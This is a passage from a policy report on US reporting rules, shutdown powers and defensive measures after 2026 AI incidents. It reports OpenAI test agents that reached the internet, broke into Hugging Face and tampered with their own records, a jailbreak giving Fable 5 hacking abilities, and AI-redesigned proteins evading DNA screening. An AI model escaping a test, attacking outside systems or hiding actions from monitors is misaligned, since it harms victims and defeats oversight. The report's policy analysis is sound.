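A reporting deadline limits only the time between a company's discovery and its report. In the case of the Hugging Face attack, 69 days had already passed between the first message on 12 May and OpenAI's discovery on 20 July. A company that used all the time allowed would report to California on day 84 and to New York on day 72. New York's much stricter rule would shorten the total by only about 14 per cent, and both reports would arrive after the attack, which began on day 60. OpenAI went public on day 70, sooner than either law would have required.

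If the reporting period had started when an OpenAI team saw agents on the internet in late May, a report would have been due by 3 June in New York and 15 June in California, even if "late May" means 31 May. Officials would have had between 26 and 38 days before the attack began. So it matters a great deal whether a company "discovers" an incident when one of its researchers sees something odd or when its managers understand what it means. By OpenAI's account, the leaders handling the July security incident didn't know what that team had seen in May.

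The definition of an incident is a harder problem. California's covers loss of control or theft of a model's weights only if someone is hurt. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The agents that tampered with their own records might fit that last category, though a lawyer could argue either way. The visits to the SEC and Census sites almost certainly don't fit, and the strange behaviour in May would have been hard to fit. California keeps these reports confidential, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed one.

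A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can also reward a company for not looking. Suppose two developers have the same accident on the same day. The one with good monitoring finds it within a day and must report it within 15 more. The other finds it three months later and then has the same 15 days to report it. Both have obeyed the law, but the government learns of the second accident about three months later because that company neglected its monitoring.

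Federal health privacy law addresses part of this problem by treating a hospital as having discovered a data breach on the day it would have known about it by exercising reasonable diligence, even if its staff noticed later. An AI rule could do the same, but regulators would have to decide what reasonable diligence means for a company running thousands of agents at once. Four people familiar with OpenAI's training practices told Reuters that its tests produce so much data that staff sometimes struggle to keep up. A court might accept that as an excuse or treat it as proof of negligence, so lawmakers would do better to specify in advance how closely a developer must watch its agents.

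### The November work on a national standard

CNA reported that the task force's November talks covered reporting standards for developers and legal protection for infrastructure companies that come forward. By early December, the White House had not published a draft standard or a plan for the legal protection.

Without legal protection, a power company that reports an attack may be giving its regulator and its customers' lawyers evidence of weak security. If it stays silent, CISA can't warn other power companies about the same attack.

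Protecting companies that report attacks could let careless ones escape the consequences. Aviation has a workable compromise, in which a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, but crimes and accidents don't qualify. A similar rule for AI attacks could stop regulators from punishing a company on the basis of a report it filed promptly, while leaving it liable for harm that other evidence proves.

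Protection of this kind mainly helps victims, but the victim in July, Hugging Face, went to law enforcement within days without any promise of immunity. OpenAI had the missing information and didn't yet know that it had anything to report. A national standard could let developers file a short first notice when they see agents getting around their controls, even before they know whether anyone outside was affected, and correct it later. This would produce some false alarms, and the government would need staff to read the notices. But a notice filed in late May could have reached officials about six weeks before the attack.

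## Legal powers to slow or stop an AI system

If OpenAI had told federal officials in late May 2026 that its agents were getting onto the internet, the officials could have asked the company to halt its tests, but forcing it to would have been much harder. No federal statute gives anyone a general power to order a company to switch off a dangerous AI model, so officials have to adapt laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. The Commerce Department used export law this way on 12 June, and two of Anthropic's models went offline the same evening.

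### What officials could use tomorrow

Seven existing powers come closest to what officials would need.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Whom it binds | Main weakness for stopping a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | A need of national defence | The president, or an agency acting for him | Companies whose goods, services or information the government needs | Congress wrote it to get things made |
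| Emergency economic powers | A declared emergency over a threat from wholly or largely outside the country | The president | Anyone under US jurisdiction, in dealings that involve a foreign interest | Fits an accident at an American company badly |
| Export controls | A risk that foreigners will get sensitive technology | Commerce | Exporters, including companies that give foreigners access inside the US | Americans can go on using the model |
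| Procurement bans and supply-chain designations | A decision to stop buying; for a designation, a risk that an adversary could sabotage a system | The president and agency heads | Agencies and their contractors | Everyone else can go on using the model |
| CISA directives | A known or suspected threat to federal networks | Homeland Security, through CISA | Civilian federal agencies | No power over the developer |
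| FTC authority | Deception, or serious injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid | The FTC, with a court for urgent cases | Most companies | Usually slow, and needs harm to consumers |
| Computer-crime law | Intentional access to a computer without authorisation | Prosecutors and courts | People and companies | Hard to prove intent when an agent acts by itself |

The Defense Production Act lets a president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers and direct scarce materials or facilities towards national defence. Biden used the act's information-gathering power for his reporting rule, and a president could demand such reports again as long as Congress keeps renewing the act. A lawyer might argue that the power over facilities extends to assigning a data centre's computers to other work, which would leave a dangerous model without computers to run on. No president is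 known to have tried this, and a court could well decide that Congress never meant to allow it.

Emergency economic powers would work better against a Chinese company's model than against an American one, because the statute that grants them requires a threat that comes largely from abroad. The statute also exempts information and informational materials. Judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok in 2020, and a developer would surely argue that a model's answers are information.

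The government has the most control over its own use of AI. CISA could tell civilian agencies to disconnect a model within hours, and the president could tell every agency to stop buying it. Neither step would protect the water utility in the earlier example, because criminals could keep using the model.

The FTC can act against the developer itself and can sometimes get a harmful system switched off. In a 2023 settlement, it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security. Cases like that take years. The agency can ask a court for an urgent injunction, but it has to argue that the company is deceiving or injuring consumers, and a model that only the company's own staff use may have no consumers.

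Prosecutors can't charge an AI agent with a crime, and they would have trouble charging OpenAI because it apparently didn't intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. A company that kept such agents running after learning what they were doing would have a weaker defense. Victims can also sue under the computer-crime law and ask a judge to order the company to stop, though by then the break-in has already happened.

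None of the seven powers clearly lets the government order a halt to a dangerous model that runs only inside an American company with American staff. For a model already on the market, export controls have come closest to doing so.

### The letter that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June as a public version of its most advanced model. Its safeguards sent questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model. The government then said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that gave Fable the hacking abilities of Mythos. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*).

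Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), it required any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, to have a licence to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's own foreign employees needed one too. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off everyone, although CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the letter did not order a general shutdown.

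The most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to the law and policy site Just Security. The act lets Commerce tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has sent many such letters to American companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Nobody is known to have used these rules on a specific frontier model before, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

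After the letter, Anthropic took its models down within hours, while the "act" step in the water utility case took 14 days. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export bureau, told a House committee that the department had made its decision without an interagency review and that none was required.

But the models went offline for everyone only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. A developer that checked passports could have kept serving Americans, including criminals, and its American staff could have kept using the model internally.

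The letter's legality is doubtful too. Three days after it arrived, Rozenshtein (2026) found in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog objected that the export rules apply when someone releases controlled technology to a foreigner, whereas the letter required a licence for the models themselves and did not identify any controlled material in their answers. Commerce may have been worried about answers users could get in future, but its export bureau has said that potential access isn't a release.

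The digital rights group EFF objects on free speech grounds. It fought export controls on encryption software in the 1990s and helped establish that the First Amendment protects code.

The case for the letter is that wrongly leaving access open could do more harm than wrongly suspending it. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* says that if officials think a jailbreak could give foreigners a powerful hacking tool, they should stop access first and argue about the technical details later. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, that competitors' public models could do the same things, and that the company had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Commerce did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the suspension prevented any harm.

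On 26 June Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models after 18 days. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). A dispute about one jailbreak therefore gave the government some influence over models Anthropic had not yet released.

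The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the letter imposed the compulsory preclearance that Trump's order of 2 June had ruled out, with even less process than the voluntary framework. The order's licensing clause didn't limit export law, so the letter probably didn't breach it, but the complaint about process is fair. According to a statement in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments", but through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

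### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The administration had already used its power as a customer against Anthropic, in a dispute over contract terms that had little to do with a dangerous model. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the company refused to loosen those terms. In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, according to the R Street Institute.

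In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The government generally reserves that label for companies with links to foreign adversaries, and had reportedly never before publicly applied it to an American company.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it, ruling that the company had "not satisfied the stringent requirements" for a suspension. In the other case, a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction pausing the designation. Neither ruling settled whether the designation was lawful, and News Anyway reported in early July that the litigation was continuing.

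A designation like this would do little for safety, because it keeps a model out of government and some contractors' work but still lets the public buy it. The dispute could also make voluntary cooperation harder, because officials who want early access to Anthropic's models, or prompt notice when something goes wrong, are asking a company that is suing the Pentagon.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced a bill that would replace this improvisation with a specific power. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), OpenAI had taken responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face two days earlier.

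The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would cover only AI systems that meet two tests. First, the system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. Second, the company running it must offer it to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the second test would miss a start-up whose only large model came out this year, because the model earned nothing last year. Homeland Security could fix this in the annual update to the definitions that the bill would require.

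Within 90 days, the department would have to write rules requiring covered companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely. Companies would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. The bill counts these events:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
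- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting hold of its own weights without authorisation
- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage

If Homeland Security determined that such an incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, from suspending some accounts to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and logs, and the department would verify that the company had obeyed.

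The bill would fine companies up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so the larger fine would take roughly 15 per cent of its revenue. That would be painful, but a company that expected to win a race worth much more might be willing to pay it for a while. The bill also lets the Attorney General go to court, and ignoring a judge's order is riskier than paying a fine.

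The power would not work on open-weight models such as GLM-5.2. Rep. Lieu's office confirms that the bill as written leaves them out, because a developer can't fix or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

### Would it have stopped the attack on Hugging Face?

OpenAI would almost certainly be a covered company. It is less clear whether the bill would cover the model that led the attack, because OpenAI had not released it. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that companies offer to others. But that requirement appears in the definition of a covered company, while the definition of covered technology depends only on the cost of computing. A company that qualifies because of a public model might therefore have the same duties for its private ones, though a court could read the text either way.

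The bigger obstacle is that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. Under the bill, red-teaming must take place in a controlled environment, and the government could argue that the agents left that environment when they reached the internet. OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still running and counted as "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

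Even if the government had won that argument, the order would probably have come too late. Hugging Face had stopped OpenAI's agents by 13 July, but OpenAI did not trace the attack to them until 20 July, so its report would not have been due until 4 August. A shutdown order could still have prevented another attack. It could have prevented this one only if the bill had treated what one OpenAI team saw in late May as an incident known to the company.

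Lawmakers could fix the first problem with one sentence that ends the testing exclusion as soon as a system reaches a computer outside the test. Companies could still provoke bad behaviour in a sealed laboratory without reporting every result, but they would have to report an escape, even if it began as an experiment.

### The FRONTIER Act

H.R. 9925 comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who introduced it on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is much broader. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that Biden's order used, and its requirements increase with a company's size:

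- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and tell Commerce about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a safety framework, hire an annual auditor and report regularly on the risks of models they use internally.
- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need an independent verification organisation, licensed by Commerce, to judge whether their precautions are adequate.

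The verification organisation would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of concluding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Under the White House accord, an outside auditor's warning goes no further than the company's board.

Both bills would let the government shut a model down, but under different conditions.

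| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| What allows an order | A covered incident that has already occurred | An imminent risk of catastrophe |
| Who decides | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Commerce, after consulting a new under secretary for AI security |
| Models used only inside a company | Unclear | Covered |
| Appeal to the department | Petition within 48 hours; decision within 5 days | Application within 10 days; decision within 30 days |
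| Appeal to a court | Petition within 60 days | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims |
| How long an order lasts | No fixed limit | Up to 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days, renewable, for a final one |

In the water utility case, testers had shown that a model could attack the controllers, but nobody had yet used it for an attack. Homeland Security couldn't act under the AI Kill Switch Act because no incident had occurred. Commerce could act under the FRONTIER Act if it found that an attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

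The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report of the Hugging Face attack, because it counts any loss of control as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt and even if it happens during a test. The 72-hour reporting period would have started once the developer had enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that control had been lost, possibly in late May. But a break-in at a software library probably wouldn't threaten 50 lives, so Commerce would have struggled to justify an order. Congress could combine the FRONTIER Act's early reports with the AI Kill Switch Act's lower threshold for stopping a system.

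The FRONTIER Act would also regulate the kind of power that Commerce used in June. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce would have to give written reasons, offer a hearing and send the order to Congress within three days. A future administration might still avoid these steps by citing a different reason, such as the risk that a model will reach a foreign rival.

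Courts would play a small part at first. The June controls lasted 18 days, and a provisional order of that length could end before a court reviewed its merits. This makes sense if the danger is real, because a lawsuit could otherwise delay a shutdown past W. But if officials are mistaken or want to punish a company, the company could lose 45 days of sales with little recourse. The written reasons and the notice to Congress are therefore important, though they are weaker safeguards than a quick court ruling.

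### Testing bills and a bigger budget for CAISSI

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a bill, S. 2938, to find dangerous models before their release. It would set up a mandatory evaluation programme at the Energy Department and bar developers that refuse to take part from deploying advanced systems. In September the senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote, citing the summer's rogue agents and arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The programme would help less with a model that does damage before its developer tries to deploy it, as OpenAI's prototype did.

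A separate bill by Obernolte would put CAISSI into law. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, about twice what the centre received for 2026. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure, Roll Call reported. Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

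At $20 million, the centre's budget would be a quarter of the British institute's, while the larger amount would give it slightly more than the institute has. A law would also make the centre harder for a president to abolish, but it wouldn't let the centre stop a release. The centre would contribute to a shutdown mainly by providing evidence, which Commerce would need to defend an emergency order.

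### Prospects after the election

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their vote, according to Lau and colleagues.

The current Congress sits until 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then expires. Lieu wants the AI Kill Switch Act passed before that date and argues that it "can be done in a lame duck session", the weeks between an election and the new Congress. In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, and Republicans still control the House's agenda. Lieu will have more influence in January, when he becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat.

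Republican Senator John Kennedy was less hopeful that Congress would pass an AI law this year, although he has his own kill-switch bill. His bill would let companies control the switch, and he planned to ask the Senate in September to pass it without a formal vote. He thought a broader AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably in the lame-duck session too, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

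Democrats also disagree about which committee should write the new rules. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a special committee on AI, and Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Chuck Schumer for the Senate leadership, supported a joint committee of both chambers. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense", according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Schumer won on 1 December without saying which option he supported. In the House, some incoming Democratic chairs have lobbied against a special panel to protect their own authority.

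A special committee could bring together experts on cyberattacks, biology and AI, subjects that existing committees handle separately. But it would need time to hire staff and settle its powers, and other committees might still insist on reviewing its bills. The House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group with more than two dozen members from both parties, may be able to start work sooner. It plans to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen and advise Congress, though a caucus can't pass bills or issue subpoenas.

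The president is a bigger obstacle. In September Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX". Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes there to send him a bill. If he vetoed it and every member voted, overriding the veto would take votes from about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

Some Republicans would probably vote for a narrow bill. Hawley, Moran and Obernolte have all written one with a Democrat, and Cruz hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". Trump might find it awkward to veto rules based on the accord he signed. A serious attack could change votes faster than negotiation, as WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) suggests, but officials would then not have the new powers during the emergency in which they first needed them.

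### What the states supply, and whether Congress should override them

Until Congress acts, only states have binding laws specifically about frontier AI safety. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and it protects employees who warn about them. WilmerHale notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. Together, the three states can obtain more safety information from companies than the federal government can demand.

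States still can't do much to stop a model. California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, but the law doesn't let any official order a shutdown. A state attorney general could go to court under general consumer protection law, but would face many of the same problems as the FTC.

Obernolte and Trahan first proposed overriding these laws in June, in a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state rules on AI development for three years, as Mollenkamp reported for Roll Call. The FRONTIER Act's narrower override would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office says the act targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce their general laws.

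Supporters of the bill want one set of rules. Rep. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, said in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office that he prefers clear national standards to a "fifty-state patchwork". A single standard would also let a company report an incident once, to officials with access to intelligence. States would keep some role, because their attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue companies that broke the rules.

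Opponents of overriding state AI laws don't want to give up working laws for a federal system that may be weaker or arrive late. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to leave state laws in place. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has also opposed overriding them with a comprehensive federal law. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have a year or more to publish their safety frameworks, so Congress would need to keep the state laws in force until the federal duties began.

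The bill's wording gives opponents an argument against it. The federal duties apply only to models above the computing threshold, but the ban on state rules covers AI models in general. Commerce could raise the threshold but couldn't lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, the federal duties would not cover those models, and states could not apply their own safety rules to them.

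On 19 November, Trahan outlined a different approach that would make the federal rules a floor, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in place. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. By late November, Trahan had not published the text, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Lieu is drafting a separate bill with a federal floor and would oppose a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling.

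A federal minimum standard wouldn't remove the patchwork of state laws, because a company would still have to follow the strictest state. For incident reports, though, California already lets a developer meet its reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent. If Congress wrote a strong standard and other states accepted it the same way, companies could file one report, and states could still regulate dangers Congress missed.

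## Protecting computer networks and public health from AI-enabled attacks

Even when officials can't force a company to withdraw an AI model, they can protect the targets people might use it to attack. They can help a utility patch its controllers before criminals reach them, or detect an outbreak while it is small. They don't need access to the model to do this. For an open-weight model like GLM-5.2, which nobody can recall, these defenses may be the only option left. But the government owns few of the targets, so other people have to do most of the work.

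### From a software flaw to an installed patch

Someone finds a software flaw and tells the vendor, who confirms it and writes a patch that every owner of the software then has to install. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* sets out the government's part in five steps: the agency collects reports, analyses them, works with the vendor on a fix, allows users time to apply it and then publishes the details.

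AI can save an attacker time at two points in this sequence. Before a patch exists, a model can find the flaw. After the vendor releases a patch, the attacker can compare the old and new code to see what changed, then have a model write an attack on everyone who hasn't installed the patch. ExploitBench, the browser test CAISI used, roughly measures this second skill.

Owners can't speed up as easily. A hospital has to check that a patch won't break its scanners, and a utility may have to wait for a quiet night to restart a pump. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws CISA knew attackers were using, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time for a full fix rose to 43 days.

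If the water utility took 43 days to act instead of 14, its response would take 74 days instead of 45. That would be two weeks too late even if the criminals needed 60 days. The Verizon figure covers many kinds of organisation, so a real utility could be faster or slower.

Defenders can use the same models as attackers. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), from the National Academies, which advise the government on science, concludes that basic security must improve quickly and that AI can help. The National Academies quoted Giovanni Vigna, one of its authors, as saying AI "may shift the advantage to the defenders" if there is enough investment and collaboration. But every flaw a model finds needs a patch, and if installing patches is the slow part, finding flaws faster could make security worse for a while.

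Time to prepare may be short. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that by most assessments, China will have models with similar hacking skills within about a year, if it doesn't already.

### Section 2 of the June order

The White House order that set up voluntary early access to models also gave agencies a list of defensive tasks. Section 2 set a deadline of 2 July 2026 for all of them except a hiring task, due on 1 August.

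| Task | Who | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritise the defence of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | No clear public confirmation |
| Prioritise the defence of military systems | Defense Department | No clear public confirmation |
| Issue directives to protect civilian agencies | CISA | Done on 10 June |
| Expand AI defensive tools and help states, hospitals, banks and utilities get them | CISA | Partly done at most |
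| Set up a clearinghouse for flaws and patches | Treasury | Announced on 14 July, 12 days late |
| Look for grant money for AI tools that detect flaws | Office of Management and Budget | No announced result |
| Expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | No announced result |

The two defence and intelligence tasks may well be complete even without a public announcement, since agencies have reasons to keep such work quiet. The tasks would also be hard to fail, because the order requires only "appropriate and expeditious action".

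CISA's directive is the clearest success. Issued eight days after the order, it tells civilian agencies to check four things about a flaw: whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether the attack would give them control of the system. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria, according to Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, a legal analysis. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that meeting three of the criteria is enough. Federal deadlines used to average two to three weeks.

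The directive takes into account how much staff can do. CISA found that only 1 per cent of the flaws at one large agency would need the three-day fix, while more than 60 per cent could wait for the next system update. For the worst flaws, the agency must also check whether an intruder has already got in, because a patch would not remove them.

Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the new timelines, so it is too early to judge the results. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could patch in three days. Mondaq calls the deadlines "bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance doesn't cover flaws with no patch. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a Tuesday in October that agencies had until that Thursday to deal with exploited flaws in PHP,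 a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites.

If the utilities in the example had patched in three days, the response would have taken 34 days instead of 45, but the directive doesn't apply to them. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy thinks this suggests the administration worries about AI attacks on organisations with few defences. That worry is reasonable. A hospital with one computer technician needs somebody to install patches at least as much as it needs a better tool for finding flaws.

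### Gold Eagle

The White House named the clearinghouse Gold Eagle. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said an earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days to create it instead of 30, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). The Treasury missed the 30-day deadline but created the clearinghouse well within the 90 days first proposed.

Gold Eagle is meant to keep companies and agencies from duplicating effort on the same flaws. Participants send in flaws their AI tools have found, and the system removes duplicates and checks that the flaws are real. Government and industry engineers then decide which to fix first. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the clearinghouse was already collecting flaws at its launch and that models such as Anthropic's Mythos would help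 look for more. In August, CISA and the Treasury added an intake tool that feeds valid reports into the platform CISA already uses to coordinate with vendors, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

The White House (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before". Experts told Geller (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026) that such promises were overblown, though they thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Their doubts make sense, because sorting reports speeds up the early steps of the sequence, and most of the 43 days are probably spent on the last one. Gold Eagle also can't order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that, at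 the launch, the administration hadn't settled which agency would run the programme day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

The data question is serious because a collection of unfixed flaws would be extremely useful to a thief. In July officials were still building a way to share the information without leaks. In *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, Bracken (2026) reported that House members questioned bank regulators about their defences on 1 December, after a breach of a Treasury system. Companies deciding whether to send their flaws to Gold Eagle will have noticed that the breach was at the Treasury, though it doesn't mean the attackers got near Gold Eagle.

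Participation is voluntary. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told Bessent that a purely voluntary system would put the banks at risk. Bessent replied that the order struck a good balance between innovation and safety. Large banks have strong reasons to take part anyway, but the small operators the order mentions are less likely to have staff free to do so.

### The agency that has to do the work

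CISA lost nearly 1,000 people, about a third of its workforce, between Trump's return to office and mid-2025, according to press reports cited in a letter from the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026). Democrats who oppose the cuts wrote the letter, but the administration's own plans suggest it thinks the cuts went too far. In March 2026 the acting director announced more than 300 new hires. In June the Homeland Security secretary said rebuilding would take about 12 months once the Senate confirmed a permanent director.

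But the administration's proposed 2027 budget would cut nearly 900 more posts. Even without that cut, 300 hires would replace less than a third of the people who left. The agency's budget was about $3 billion in 2025, and the administration asked Congress to cut it by nearly $500 million for 2026.

CISA is losing experience, which is harder to replace than headcount. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led its work on software flaws, announced in October that she was leaving after nearly six years (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). She is leaving as AI tools are producing more flaws than before. Infrastructure operators have told GAO that CISA answers requests late, shares information inconsistently and leaves them unsure whom to call (Defense Daily, *Critical Infrastructure Stakeholders Cite Challenges In Working With CISA, GAO Reports*).

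Other parts of the plan are still pending. The AI information-sharing centre that the 2025 Action Plan proposed doesn't seem to exist yet, since in late November WilmerHale expected Congress to ask about CISA's "efforts to stand up" such a centre. Gold Eagle handles software flaws and isn't obviously the place to report an AI agent's attack on a power company. GAO also wants better assessments of what AI could do to each critical sector. As of July 2026, CISA was waiting for a White House review of infrastructure policy, so the department expected to need until 31 March 2027 to finish that work.

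### The law that expires on 11 December

Companies share information about attacks partly because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they do. The act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it. It has lapsed twice before, for six weeks from 1 October 2025 and for three days from 31 January 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026).

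A White House official told reporters in July that without the law Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged". The law has already lapsed more than once, but Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of security companies that share threat data, said he hadn't seen much change in sharing without a long-term extension. Companies that already trust each other probably keep sharing data, but a power company's lawyers, asked for the first time whether to report an unfixed flaw to the Treasury, are more likely to say no if the law's protection might end next month.

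Hardly anyone in Congress opposes the law itself. The House put an extension through 2035 into its annual defence bill, and 35 business groups have asked negotiators to keep it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't accept a long renewal without a free speech provision to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict what people post (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)). A stopgap spending bill set the law's current deadline, which falls on the day government funding runs out. Early in December Congress still hadn't agreed on spending totals, as Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported, so another short extension looks more likely than a ten-year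 one.

Renewing the act would leave some reporting problems unsolved. Experts told GAO that AI-specific threats are awkward to report under the act because it predates generative AI. A separate rule that would require infrastructure operators to report major attacks to CISA has been under White House review since 1 October.

### Defences against a biological attack

Section 2 does not cover biology. Defences against biological attacks work in a different order, because the best chance to stop an attack comes before anyone is infected.

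**Screening DNA orders.** Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Someone using an AI model's instructions to build a virus might well have to get past this check. Most large suppliers screen voluntarily, but no general federal law requires them to.

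AI can also weaken DNA screening. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that it had used AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins so that their DNA sequences looked unfamiliar but the proteins might still work. The screening software missed many of them. After its makers patched it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to function. The team worked only on computers, so nobody knows how many of the proteins would have been harmful.

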